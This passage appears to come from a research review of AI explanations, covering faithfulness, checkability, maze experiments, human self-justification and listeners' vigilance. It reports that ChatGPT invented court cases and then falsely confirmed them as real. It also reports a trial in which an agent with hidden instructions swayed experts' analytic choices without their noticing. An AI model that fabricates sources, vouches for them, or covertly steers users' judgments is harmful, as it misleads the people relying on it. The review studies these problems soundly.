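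Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, see people's preference for simple explanations over likelier ones as a reason for caution, whereas Miller suggested that systems meant to earn trust should take account of it. They also cite Koehler's finding that merely presenting an explanation for a claim makes people think the claim is more likely to be true. They ask whether an explanation system should exploit such human limitations or protect people from them. A simple, plausible but unlikely explanation would help persuade users to accept the computer's conclusion, but a designer who wants them to know the truth might have to give a less satisfying one.

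Weld and Bansal describe a medical model whose error was exposed by the less satisfying kind of explanation. Caruana and colleagues trained the model to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, using a method that shows each factor's contribution as a simple graph. One graph showed that a history of asthma lowered the predicted risk. Any physician would expect the opposite, and when the researchers checked the data, they concluded that asthma patients had probably survived more often because they received prompt and aggressive treatment. The model was highly accurate on its test data but would probably have underestimated the danger to an asthmatic who had not yet had that treatment. The graph was useful because it showed the model using asthma in a way no doctor would. Training a system to cite doctors' reasons would have rewarded it for leaving asthma out of its explanation.

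### Texts with the shape of justifications

Critics of language models' explanations can reach a similar conclusion without assuming any pressure to persuade. As Sarkar (2024) describes in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, a model asked to explain an answer it has just given runs again and predicts a new text, word by word, that satisfies the request. It doesn't use a record of the calculations that produced the answer. Sarkar describes the new text as a sample "from the space of texts with the shape of justifications" and calls such texts "exoplanations" because they lie outside the process they are supposed to describe.

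Lawyers in New York submitted a brief that cited court decisions invented by ChatGPT. They had tried to check the citations by asking ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it answered that they were and could be found in reputable legal databases. This answer looked like verification, but it came from the same source as the error, so it added no independent evidence.

Sarkar's argument assumes that a model has no access to information about its own processing when it writes an explanation. This is an empirical question, and the answer could differ between models. The argument is also weaker for reasoning traces than for post-hoc explanations, because the model writes a trace before its answer and the trace can influence that answer. Even if the assumption is true, it only supports a conclusion about faithfulness. An unfaithful explanation can still help a reader catch an error if it contains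 a figure that refutes the answer.

Sarkar accepts much of this. People rarely mention neurons or low-level psychology when they explain their own behaviour either, and their explanations still work well in everyday communication. If someone asks an AI for a spreadsheet formula, explaining how the formula works is more useful than explaining how the language model works. Sarkar therefore wants chatbots to keep giving justifications, but with a disclaimer that these do not describe the model's process, and with arguments for and against the answer.

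### Resemblance without the wish to convince

Several of these critics recommend human forms of explanation themselves, so the step about training doesn't apply to every kind of resemblance. Jacovi and Goldberg reject persuasion as a goal, but their own remedy, in which the system decides first and then selects evidence for its decision, borrows the contrastive form that Miller found in human explanations. Weld and Bansal recommend that explanations be conversations, so that users can ask for more detail until they are satisfied. They want these conversations to follow the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for cooperative speakers, one of which is to be truthful.

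Jin and colleagues express this distinction by saying that an AI system should explain itself in human "language" but not necessarily in the "words" a human would choose. Suppose a classifier labels an insect a bee because of the flower it is sitting on. A heat map that covers the flower may only puzzle the viewer. If a caption adds that the classifier relied on the flower, the viewer can see at once that the reason is poor. The caption makes the explanation more human in form without making its content any more like a human reason. The pressure that Jacovi and Goldberg describe comes from rewarding human content, and nothing in the argument shows that plain prose must create it too. Plain prose carries a risk only if developers also train or select it for how well it convinces people.

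Faithfulness, the alternative the critics prefer, doesn't guarantee that an explanation is useful. A complete list of a neural network's calculations would be perfectly faithful, but it would help almost nobody find a mistake. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) argues that an explanation must be plausible to be intelligible, and intelligible to be useful. The captioned flower is a counterexample if "plausible" means resembling the reasons people would give. The claim is more defensible if "plausible" means only that people can understand the explanation. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) has two separate requirements, that people can understand an explanation and that it gives the real reason for the decision. It calls trying to satisfy users a slippery slope, and gives the hypothetical example of a company that meets European rules on explaining automated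 decisions by having GPT-3, an early language model, write whatever users are likely to accept.

People can miss an AI's error even when the explanation meets both demands. For this reason, Jin and colleagues treat making explanations faithful and keeping them from misleading people as separate objectives. A classifier may rely on exactly the part of the scan that a surgeon would examine and still assign the tumour the wrong grade. A faithful heat map will then highlight the tumour, and the wrong grade will seem reasonable to the surgeon.

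## The case that checkability matters more than resemblance

A third view holds that an explanation helps people catch errors when it lets them test the answer with less effort than working it out alone, and that its resemblance to human explanations matters little. Highlighting a tumour shows a surgeon which part of the image influenced the classifier, but she can't use the highlighting to test the grade. On this view, resembling a human explanation doesn't make an explanation checkable, because people produce sales pitches as well as proofs, worked solutions and laboratory notebooks. A reader can go through a proof line by line, and a chemist can repeat a measurement from someone else's notebook.

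### Fok and Weld's argument

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) considers a person who receives an AI's recommendation on a single case and then makes the final decision. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation allows the two together to do better than either would alone only if it helps the person verify the recommendation.

Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. Without help, a person has to search, dead ends included, to find out whether any path leads from the entrance to the exit. If the AI answers "yes" and marks a path, the person can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, for which a proposed solution is quick to check but nobody knows a fast general way to find one. The check can't show that no path exists. If the marked path crosses a wall, another may still work, so the person has to go back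 to searching.

Suppose an AI predicts that a defendant will reoffend and lists the weight it gave to age, previous convictions and other features. The judge can see what the model relied on, but she cannot tell from the weights whether the prediction is right, because the outcome also depends on events that neither she nor the model can predict. She can compare the weights with her own opinion of what matters, but they can easily match it even when the prediction is wrong.

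The format of an explanation doesn't determine whether it is checkable. An AI asked where Albert Einstein was born might answer "Ulm" and highlight the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace. The reader can confirm the answer from that sentence alone. Another AI might call a film review positive and highlight its praise for the special effects. If the review ends by calling the film terrible, the reader finds that out only by reading the rest.

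Fok and Weld add that a checkable explanation need not be faithful, as the example of Brazil's population figures illustrated. They limit this claim to single decisions and accept that developers who want to debug a model may need a faithful explanation.

Their arithmetic shows how much a good check is worth. Suppose an AI that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories is right only 10 per cent of the time, while a person called Avery is right 80 per cent of the time. If the explanations let Avery recognise every correct answer, Avery can accept those and work out the rest alone:

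0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%

So even a poor AI can improve on a good human judge. The example leaves out the time Avery spends checking, which would be considerable with an AI that is wrong nine times out of ten.

Fok and Weld support the argument with a table of 29 results from earlier experiments. By their classification, the explanations allowed verification in five cases, and in all five the person and the AI did better together than either did alone. That happened in only three of the other 24 cases, and in those three it also happened when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, so the explanations may have contributed nothing. Written rationales worked for trivia questions but failed for predicting stock prices, as one would expect if checkability matters more than resemblance to human explanations.

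The table is only suggestive. Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and the results of the studies they classified were already known. The five successes also involved puzzles and questions with definite answers, so the type of task may explain part of the pattern.

Explanations that people cannot check may still be of some use. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed an experiment on detecting deceptive texts and found that all three types of explanation reliably improved people's accuracy. This is a less demanding standard than Fok and Weld's, since people can become more accurate by deferring to an AI that is better than they are. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) combined 1,955 results from 420 papers reporting experiments with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by about half a standard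 deviation. In the 171 results that also covered the AI alone, people with AI did about a third of a standard deviation worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. Gains over people alone were larger in experiments with explanations, but this analysis was exploratory and doesn't show that the explanations caused the larger gains.

### Experiments with mazes

One of the five successes in Fok and Weld's table is a set of experiments designed to vary how much effort checking takes. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suspected that earlier experiments had found no benefit because checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. They ran five studies with 731 people recruited online in the United States. The task was to find which of a maze's four possible exits could be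 reached, and a simulated AI suggested one. The AI was right 80 per cent of the time, close to the 83.5 per cent that people achieved in pilot tests. When it was wrong, its path went through a wall.

The first study, with 340 people, used small mazes of 10 by 10 squares, medium ones of 25 by 25 and large ones of 50 by 50. Half the participants saw only the suggested exit, and half also saw the path marked on the maze. The marked path made no detectable difference to overreliance in the small and medium mazes but reduced it in the large ones. The path saves little effort in a small maze, which is easy to solve anyway, but in a large one, tracing a line is far less work than searching for a route.

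In the second study, another 170 people received the path as written directions ("left, up, right") beside the maze. They overrelied on the AI more than people who saw the marked path, and no less than people who had no explanation. The directions described the same route in ordinary words, much as a person might over the telephone, but readers had to match each word to the maze.

In the fourth study, 114 people worked on large mazes and earned either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct answer. Overreliance was lower at the higher rate.

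| Conditions compared | Maze | Difference in overreliance (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only, marked path | Small | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) |
| Answer only, marked path | Medium | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) |
| Answer only, marked path | Large | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) |
| Written directions, marked path | Medium | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) |
| Written directions, marked path | Large | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) |
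| 1-cent bonus, 50-cent bonus | Large | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) |

A positive number means more overreliance in the condition named first. The numbers are on the statistical model's scale, not in percentage points.

The marked paths also raised accuracy in the large mazes, according to an unplanned analysis, so they probably helped people tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones and did not just make people suspicious.

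In the fifth study, 76 people chose between earning 100 credits for doing a maze without an explanation and earning less for doing it with one. They gave up about 17 more credits for a marked path in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for a marked path than for written directions. So people valued explanations most when they saved the most work.

An exploratory third study had the most striking result but the least realistic setup. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, overreliance fell to zero among the 15 people who saw it. But a system that can detect when a path crosses a wall could reject the path without showing it to anyone. All five studies have a milder version of this problem, because every wrong answer came with a visible illegal move. A careful check therefore always exposed the error. Checking a real explanation won't always reveal a mistake, and the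 stakes in these studies were also low.

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, made something closer to a chatbot's output easier to check. They gave 125 people solutions to school mathematics problems, either as plain text or in one of three interactive formats. People who saw the steps as a diagram of connected boxes detected 85.6 per cent of errors, compared with 73.5 per cent for plain text, and took 57.9 seconds per problem instead of 64.7. Participants had to find the faulty step, so they could not succeed by rejecting every solution. However, 450 of the 500 solutions in the pool contained a planted error, so the study provides little evidence about whether people would accept correct solutions.

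### When a check is worth making

Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is at least partly a choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. In its simplest form, the choice follows a rule. A recipient checks when

(chance the answer is wrong) × (loss if a wrong answer is accepted) × (chance a check finds the error) > cost of checking

The marked path in a large maze reduces the effort of checking the AI's answer, and the 50-cent bonus increases the loss from accepting a wrong one. Checking also takes less effort for people familiar with the type of problem, because they can follow a solution more quickly.

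As an invented illustration, suppose the recipient thinks that an answer has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, that accepting a wrong answer would cost her $2, and that a check would find the error 80 per cent of the time. The expected gain from checking is

0.1 × $2 × 0.8 = $0.16

Suppose a user will skip a check that takes $0.25 worth of her time and effort, but will make one that takes $0.10 worth. An explanation that lowers the cost of checking from $0.25 to $0.10 will therefore get her to check.

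Now suppose the explanation is also so fluent that she puts the chance of error at only 3 per cent. The expected gain falls to

0.03 × $2 × 0.8 = $0.048

and she skips even the cheap check. She will do so whenever she puts the chance of error below 6.25 per cent, the point at which the gain equals $0.10. If the AI is really wrong 10 per cent of the time, then out of 1,000 answers she accepts all 100 errors, whereas routine checking would have left 20. The same explanation has made checking easier and discouraged it.

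Citations can earn trust without being checked. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people put their own questions to a chatbot and rate their trust in the replies, which came with no links, one or five. Links raised trust even when the researchers had picked them at random from other people's questions, though random links raised it less than relevant ones. Participants inspected the links for only 193 of the 1,976 replies that had any, or 9.8 per cent, and they trusted those replies less than the ones whose links they did not inspect. The study did not record whether people would have checked the replies in some other way without the links, so it does not show that links reduce checking overall.

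Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, directly tested how a mistaken belief about the error rate affects checking, using an AI model as the reviewer. The model checked 40 business briefs, 30 per cent of which contained one wrong figure, and could look figures up in company filings. When told the true error rate, it let no wrong figures through. When told the rate was 3 per cent, it looked nothing up in 29 of the 40 reviews and let 9 briefs through with a wrong figure. The instructions gave the cost of a lookup and of a missed error, so the model may have calculated whether looking figures up was worthwhile, which people may do less consistently.

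Lijo also works out why a cheaper check can do more for quality than a better AI. In his model, a worker searches a draft until the remaining chance of an error no longer justifies more time. Suppose that an error takes 5 minutes to find on average and 10 to fix, and costs 600 minutes if it slips through. Errors then slip through in

5 ÷ (600 − 10) ≈ 0.85%

of drafts, whether the AI's drafts are wrong 2 per cent or 30 per cent of the time, because the worker spends longer on a worse AI's drafts. A better AI saves time but lets through just as many errors, until it is so accurate that checking no longer pays. Halving the search time to 2.5 minutes halves the errors that slip through. The exact result requires a worker who knows the AI's true error rate and a particular pattern of search, and it changes somewhat under other patterns.

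### Answers that people cannot check

The strongest objection to this view is that people are least able to check an AI where they most need it. A patient asks a chatbot about a scan because she can't read scans, so she can't tell whether its explanation describes the scan correctly. The same limit applies between people. Fok and Weld cite the psychologist Patrick Laughlin, who found that a group can solve a puzzle or a mathematical problem if just one member has the answer and can demonstrate it, provided the others know enough to recognise a correct solution. Fok and Weld concede that in most tasks an answer can't easily be verified, whatever the explanation.

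Ulrike von Luxburg, a computer scientist, has made a similar complaint about explanations of how a model works. According to Jessica Hullman's 2023 blog post about von Luxburg's talk, existing methods come with guarantees for simple models, where people hardly need them, but the guarantees are of little use for large neural networks. The complaint is about whether an explanation accurately describes how the model works, which a proof or a marked path doesn't need to do.

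The large mazes also show that a task can be hard to do and easy to check, and some researchers train models to write solutions that are easy to check. For other tasks, people can often check parts of an answer when they can't check the whole, which is the best reply to the objection. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification* (2026) makes this point about scientific papers, where a reader can check some things by skimming but others require close study of the argument. A judge can't verify that a defendant will reoffend, but she can compare the number of previous convictions in the explanation with the court record. The New York lawyers could have looked for ChatGPT's invented cases in a legal database.

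A partial check can also satisfy the rule. In the invented illustration, a check that costs $0.05 and finds half the errors still has an expected gain of $0.10. But 50 of the 950 answers that pass (5.3 per cent) are wrong, so a recipient who treats them as verified will trust them too much.

The part of an explanation that people can check must also bear on the answer. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that is asked which of a maze's three exits has the shortest path. If the AI marks a path to one exit, a person can confirm that the path is open but not that it is the shortest. They predict that the explanation would help only if it showed the shortest path to each exit.

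Readers may also need help finding the doubtful part of an explanation. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, split explanations of factual answers into single claims and had a stronger language model flag the bad ones. Other language models, acting as judges, then got better at telling right answers from wrong, by 2.6 to 8.6 points on a 100-point scale. But the stronger model had done the checking, so a human reader would have to trust its flags instead of the original explanation.

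Without prompting, people may check only what is easiest to check. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) describes 22 professional analysts verifying AI-generated data analyses. They first checked what the tool had done, then considered whether the result made sense once something looked wrong. An error that leaves the procedure looking normal may never prompt that second check.

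## What people do when they explain themselves

The critics' argument starts from the claim that people often explain themselves to convince others. Psychologists study a broader habit called impression management, in which people shape what they say to control how others see them. People can do this without lying, because most actions have several true explanations and some are more flattering than others.

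### Choosing among true explanations

In Malle's model, the same wish can be a reason for one thing and only a cause of another. Anne chose to study all night because she wanted to do well in a test. The same wish made her nervous about the result, but she didn't choose to be nervous. Malle, Knobe and Nelson, in *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior* (2007), use these examples to introduce two assumptions people make when they give a reason for an action. The first is that the person who acted was aware of the reason. It makes no sense to say that Anne invited Ben to dinner because he had helped paint her room if she didn't know he had helped. The second is that the action follows sensibly from the reason. For example, it is sensible for someone to go for a run if they want to get fitter and believe that running helps.

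An explainer still has choices to make, even when nobody disputes the facts:

| Action | One explanation | Another explanation | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim did not vote | She thought none of the candidates was trustworthy | She is lazy | Reason or background factor |
| Ian worked very long hours | He realised the project was due in a week | He wanted a promotion | Belief or desire |
| A woman went to an Italian café | They have the best cappuccino | She thinks they have the best cappuccino | Belief stated as fact or marked as hers |

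Saying that Kim didn't vote because she distrusts the candidates presents her as someone who considered the election and decided to stay at home. Saying that she is lazy does not, because nobody thinks "I am lazy, so I shouldn't vote". Explaining Ian's action by a belief draws attention to what he knows and how he deliberates, while explaining it by a desire draws attention to what he lacks. A speaker who says that a woman goes to a café because it has the best cappuccino endorses her judgment, but adding "she thinks" leaves room for doubt.

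In research published in 2000, Malle, Knobe and three colleagues tested this classification in four studies and then ran two more on its social uses. People changed certain features of their explanations when trying to make a particular impression, and listeners inferred the explainer's goals from those features. This is the most direct evidence for the critics' premise, because it connects the wording of an explanation to the image the explainer wants to create. It shows that people can adjust their explanations this way, but not how often they do so outside a study. The listeners' inferences also suggest that people sometimes notice impression management.

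### Explaining one's own actions

People usually have more at stake when they explain their own actions than when they explain someone else's. But a review of 173 studies, which Malle and colleagues summarise, found little or no tendency for people to attribute their own actions to the situation and other people's to personality. The psychologists Edward Jones and Richard Nisbett had proposed this tendency in 1972, and textbooks came to treat it as settled. The average difference in the review was between −0.015 and 0.095 standard deviations, and correcting for possible publication bias reduced it to zero.

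The average combined two opposite patterns. People blamed the situation more than observers did for negative events, as Jones and Nisbett had predicted, but credited it less for positive ones. People who want to look good would produce this result by taking credit for successes and making excuses for failures. It could also arise without any wish to look good, because people usually intend to succeed and so have better grounds to see a success than a failure as their own doing.

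Malle and colleagues then ran six studies and found no sign of the traditional difference, but found three others. Compared with observers, people explaining their own actions gave more reasons and fewer background factors, cited more beliefs relative to desires, and more often stated those beliefs as facts, without adding "I thought". The studies provided initial evidence that impression management, general knowledge, and whether the observer was present at the time contribute to such differences.

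These influences are hard to separate by looking at an explanation. Knobe and Malle, in *Self and Other in the Explanation of Behavior* (2002), give the example of Jessie, who punished her son because she thought he had broken a window. Jessie almost certainly knows this reason. A neighbour who hasn't heard about the window can't give it, and may instead explain the punishment by Jessie's character, calling her a tyrant. Jessie's explanation makes her look better, but she would give it even if she didn't care what the neighbour thought.

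Knobe and Malle also compare three answers to the question of why someone cleaned her desk. She might say that her parents always made her keep things tidy, that she is compulsively neat, or that she thought it would help her study. Only the last answer makes her look free and in control of what she does. So people will give a reason like this whether they want to appear in control or are simply reporting what was on their minds.

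### Sincere explanations that are wrong

Knobe and Malle write that people know the reasons for their actions "or believe they know" them. Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's earlier paper *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) gives grounds for that caution. In one experiment, 52 passers-by at a store judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings arranged in a row. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, yet nobody mentioned position when giving their reasons. When the experimenters asked directly whether position could have affected the choice, virtually everyone denied it.

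In another experiment, students memorised pairs of words and then named products of various kinds. Some had learned the pair "ocean–moon", which the researchers expected to make them think of Tide when asked for a detergent. Word pairs like this doubled the share of expected answers, from 10 to 20 per cent. Students who answered Tide explained that it was the best-known brand, that their mother used it or that they liked the box.

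Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often cannot directly observe what causes their behaviour. Instead, they infer a likely cause from common ideas about why people do such things, much as a stranger would. In several of the studies they discuss, outsiders who only read a description of the situation named the same causes as the people who had been in it. Some of the participants' explanations may still have been partly right. A student whose mother used Tide might have needed both that memory and the word pair to think of the brand.

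Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) got people to give explanations that could not be right. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to pick the more attractive face in each pair. On some trials, the experimenter then handed participants the photograph they had picked, and they explained their choice while looking at it. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected instead. Participants noticed only 13 per cent of the 354 swaps at the time, and no more than 26 per cent even counting those they later said they had noticed.

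Those who missed a swap explained a choice they had not made, and some cited details that appeared only in the wrong photograph. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had picked wasn't wearing any. The researchers compared these explanations with explanations of real choices and found no differences in how emotional, specific or certain they were.

The man who praised the earrings believed the false reason he gave, so a listener looking for signs of dishonesty would have found none. The critics' premise is about explanations that aim to convince, but these experiments show that an explanation can be convincing and wrong without that aim. The experiments involved trivial choices, though, and a person who has spent a month deciding whether to change jobs may well know more about her reasons than a shopper knows about why she chose a pair of stockings.

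### Reasoning as a way to win arguments

Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's theory connects false reasons with the wish to convince. In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), they argue that the main function of reasoning is to produce and evaluate arguments. By "function" they mean, as biologists do, an effect that explains why a trait evolved and persisted. They do not deny that reasoning has other benefits, just as feet allow people to run as well as walk. But the shape of feet suits walking better, which is strong evidence that walking is their main function.

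In this theory, communication has to benefit both speakers and listeners, or one side would give it up. Listeners risk believing falsehoods, so they consider how competent and well-meaning the speaker is and check whether the message fits what they already believe. But these precautions can also block a true message. A speaker who can't rely on trust can instead start from premises the listener accepts and show that it would be inconsistent to accept them and reject the conclusion. According to Mercier and Sperber, reasoning evolved because such exchanges made communication more reliable.

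If Mercier and Sperber are right, people should be good at finding support for what they already think and poor at finding objections to it. Psychologists have documented this tendency many times and call it confirmation bias or myside bias. Mercier and Sperber add that it affects people thinking alone who expect to defend an opinion, and that it draws them towards decisions that are easy to justify, whether or not those decisions are better. They also cite evidence that people who reason about an intuitive conclusion tend to rationalise it instead of correcting it. In a 1976 experiment, Jonathan Evans and Peter Wason gave people supposed solutions to a logic puzzle and asked for reasons, and people readily justified solutions that were wrong.

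Mercier and Sperber proposed in *The Enigma of Reason* (2017) that reasoning also serves to justify oneself and protect one's reputation. On this view, people choose which reasons to give more for their value as justifications than for their accuracy. "My mother uses it" would then be a natural reason to give for answering "Tide", because it makes the answer look sensible, whatever prompted it.

One-sidedness can even be useful. The book describes two engineers, Ella and Dick, who have to agree on whether to build a suspension bridge or a cantilever bridge. Each could research the advantages and disadvantages of both designs. Or Ella could argue for the suspension bridge and Dick for the cantilever bridge in a debate. Each would then have to find only half as many arguments, and judging an argument is often easier than thinking of it. But this works only if both engineers are present. A client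 who hears only Ella will learn little about the drawbacks of suspension bridges, and someone who listens to a single explainer is in the same position.

### Dogramaci's objections

In *What is the Function of Reasoning?* (2020), the philosopher Sinan Dogramaci finds the basic idea appealing but thinks it leaves the myside bias unexplained. Dogramaci asks what speakers gain by getting others to share their beliefs. A speaker who could make people believe whatever suited her would clearly benefit. But the myside bias only helps her spread what she already believes, which may be false, or better kept to herself, such as where to find food.

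Suppose two people disagree about whether it will rain tomorrow. If they have the same evidence, the speaker is as likely as the listener to be the irrational one, and she gains nothing by winning the argument. If she knows that she has better evidence, she can share it and doesn't need a bias toward her own view. If she has better evidence without knowing it, arguing for her own view might help, but the same habit would make her argue just as hard when her evidence was worse.

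Mercier replied to a draft of this objection. He suggested that speakers do best to assume at first that their beliefs are true and then let listeners, who evaluate arguments objectively, sort the true from the false. Dogramaci was not convinced and asked why this should be more efficient than giving some ground as soon as somebody disagrees.

Dogramaci allows that dividing the work may help in designing a bridge or proving a theorem, where the relevant considerations are hard to find. For most everyday choices they are easy to find, and people who miss them usually do so because of myside bias. On the idea that people reason to protect their reputation, Mercier and Sperber say that giving reasons tells others what to expect of the speaker and helps them decide whom to trust. But a made-up motive seems a poor guide to what someone will do or whether to trust them. Dogramaci compares the proposal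 to saying that people sleep in order to rest, which doesn't explain why rest is good for them. It is also unclear why evolution would have produced good reasoning only for use with other people, when a hunter-gatherer alone in the forest could also have benefited from it.

Dogramaci accepts that people favour their own side and make up reasons afterwards, and doubts only that anyone has explained why. Critics of human-like explanations need only the claim that people behave this way, not an account of how the behaviour evolved, so their premise can hold even if Dogramaci is right. But the distinction between manipulating listeners and defending one's own beliefs does affect how we picture the explainer. Someone with a myside bias is less like a swindler than a lawyer who believes in her client, whose arguments are one-sided but who may be as wrong as the people she convinces.

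### Analysts who repeated an AI agent's arguments

People usually assume that experts still make the decisions that matter when an AI agent does their work, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, tested this assumption in a randomised trial. The results also show what people leave out when they explain themselves.

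In *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026), Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of an action, to analyse data on a fictional farming cooperative. Working with an AI agent that wrote and ran code for them, the participants had to recommend whether the cooperative should expand or end an advisory programme for farmers. They first had to make four other decisions, which Turner lists in *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026). For instance, they chose whether to measure crop yield per hectare or relative to operating costs, and whether to weight farms equally or by production.

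Both options were always defensible, and a coin toss determined which one the agent favoured. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for that option and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The participants didn't know about the coin toss.

They chose the agent's option in 86 per cent of the four analytical decisions, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. They therefore chose an option about 86 per cent of the time when the agent argued for it and about 14 per cent when the agent argued against it, a difference of 72 points. On the final recommendation, the agent's position made a difference of only 17 points, which was not statistically significant. But in an exploratory analysis, the four earlier coin tosses alone predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations, whereas always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61 per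 cent of the time.

In 77 per cent of decisions, the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article about the trial. In 39 per cent, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. When they had an opinion and the agent disagreed, they adopted the agent's view 60 per cent of the time.

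Afterwards, participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52 per cent considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. When Herdagdelen and colleagues asked them to justify their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer.

Malle's distinction between reasons and background factors suggests one explanation for the 15 per cent. An analyst who found the argument for yield per hectare persuasive could sincerely give that argument as her reason. The agent's preference is a background factor, since it is where her reason came from, and people explaining their own actions tend to leave the background out. A request to justify a statistical method also calls for arguments about the method rather than an account of who suggested it. Participants might have left out a colleague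 who had persuaded them, too. Some may simply not have wanted to admit how much help they had had. Herdagdelen and colleagues do not establish whether participants were convinced or just went along.

Either way, someone who read only the justifications would not have known that the coin toss settled most of the choices. It was an undisclosed cause, like the word "Iran" in the film review example. Looking for mistakes would not have revealed it, because neither option was a mistake. For the same reason, we can't learn from the trial how often experts would adopt and defend a wrong answer.

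Most of the trial's other limits concern the 86 per cent figure. The researchers told the agent to take sides, and they used only one task and synthetic data. Participants knew the methods but were new to the subject, and almost a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. But taking sides may not be so unusual for an agent. KIberblick reports that without an assigned preference, the agent made the same five choices in 91 per cent of runs.

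### Explaining to learn, teach, coordinate and repair

People also give explanations when they have nobody to persuade. In a 1994 study, Michelene Chi and colleagues asked 14 schoolchildren to explain each line of a text about blood circulation to themselves, while ten others read the text twice. Both groups took a test before and after, and the children who explained the text learned more. The groups were small, but the result fits the common experience that people discover what they haven't understood when they try to put it into words.

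Teaching requires attention to what the other person doesn't know. In Miller's example of the school fight, people chose the causes they expected to be news to their partner. An explainer who cared only about getting agreement might have chosen whatever sounded most convincing. Dogramaci points out that people tend to be better off when those around them know more, so even someone quite selfish would have a reason to explain things honestly.

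People have a stronger incentive to explain themselves accurately when they are coordinating with someone. If a builder invents a reason why the pipes can't go in before Thursday, the plumber may solve the wrong problem and turn up on Wednesday, which would soon cause trouble for the builder too. A shopper who misexplains her choice of stockings faces no such consequence and probably never learns of her mistake. Mercier and Sperber include coordination among the purposes of giving reasons, although they think those reasons often misdescribe people's motives.

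People also use explanations to repair relations after they have let someone down. In 1968 the sociologists Marvin Scott and Stanford Lyman distinguished excuses, which admit that an act was bad but deny full responsibility, from justifications, which accept responsibility but deny that the act was bad. Someone who arrives late to meet a friend and blames the train offers an excuse. This is impression management, because she wants her friend to think well of her. But she is also telling the friend that she didn't forget or lose interest, and the train may really have broken down.

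The critics' claim that people "often" explain themselves to convince others is plausible, but none of these studies measures how often they do. Measuring it would be difficult because one explanation can serve several purposes. There is good evidence for the narrower claim that people can adjust an explanation to make an impression, tend to argue for what they already believe, and sometimes give false reasons in good faith. Persuasion is one documented purpose of human explanation, but people also explain themselves for purposes that reward them for being accurate.

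## How well listeners catch flaws in explanations

Listeners have ways of protecting themselves against misinformation, whether it comes from deceit or honest mistakes. Sperber, Clément and colleagues call these defences epistemic vigilance in their 2010 paper of that name, and compare them to how people walk down a crowded street. Pedestrians trust each other not to collide, but they also watch where others are heading and take more care when someone is walking erratically.

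### Checking the source and the content

Listeners can check whether a speaker is reliable, which requires her to be both competent (she has the information) and benevolent (she intends to share it). Both depend on the topic and the situation. Sperber and colleagues give the example of Joan, who is a reliable source on Japanese prints except when she is selling one. Keeping track of such details takes effort, so people often rely on a general impression of the speaker. Children as young as three prefer informants who are kind and have been right before. But adults are bad at telling from a speaker's manner whether she is lying, even with training and even when the speaker is a three-year-old.

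Listeners can also check whether what they hear fits what they already believe. Suppose you think that Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells you he is 22. Since medical training takes years, either Lucy is wrong or Gil isn't a doctor, and you will probably give up whichever belief you hold less firmly. Nobody can compare a new claim with everything they know, so Sperber and colleagues propose that people use only the beliefs that came to mind while working out what the speaker meant. This takes less effort, but listeners will miss a false claim if they know nothing that contradicts it, or if what they know doesn't come to mind.

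Some psychologists doubt that people are vigilant by default. Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues taught participants supposed facts about Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", and then signalled whether each was true or false. Participants distracted during the signal tended to remember false statements as true, as if they had believed each statement first and needed a further step to reject it. Sperber and colleagues reply that participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. Other researchers found no automatic acceptance when they used statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father". Listeners therefore seem able to question what they hear but may not bother when nothing depends on it.

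### Judging other people's arguments

In Mercier and Sperber's theory, reasoning serves listeners as well as speakers, and it should make people stricter about others' arguments than about their own. A speaker loses little by starting with a weak argument, because she can improve it if someone objects, but a listener who accepts it may end up with a false belief.

Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2015), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, tricked people into judging their own arguments as if they were someone else's. They gave 237 people recruited online five short logic problems, and participants chose one of five answers to each and explained their choice. Participants then saw each problem again, with a reminder of their own answer and an answer and argument supposedly from another participant. They could then change their answer. On one problem, the reminder showed an answer they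 had not chosen, and the "other participant's" answer and argument were really their own.

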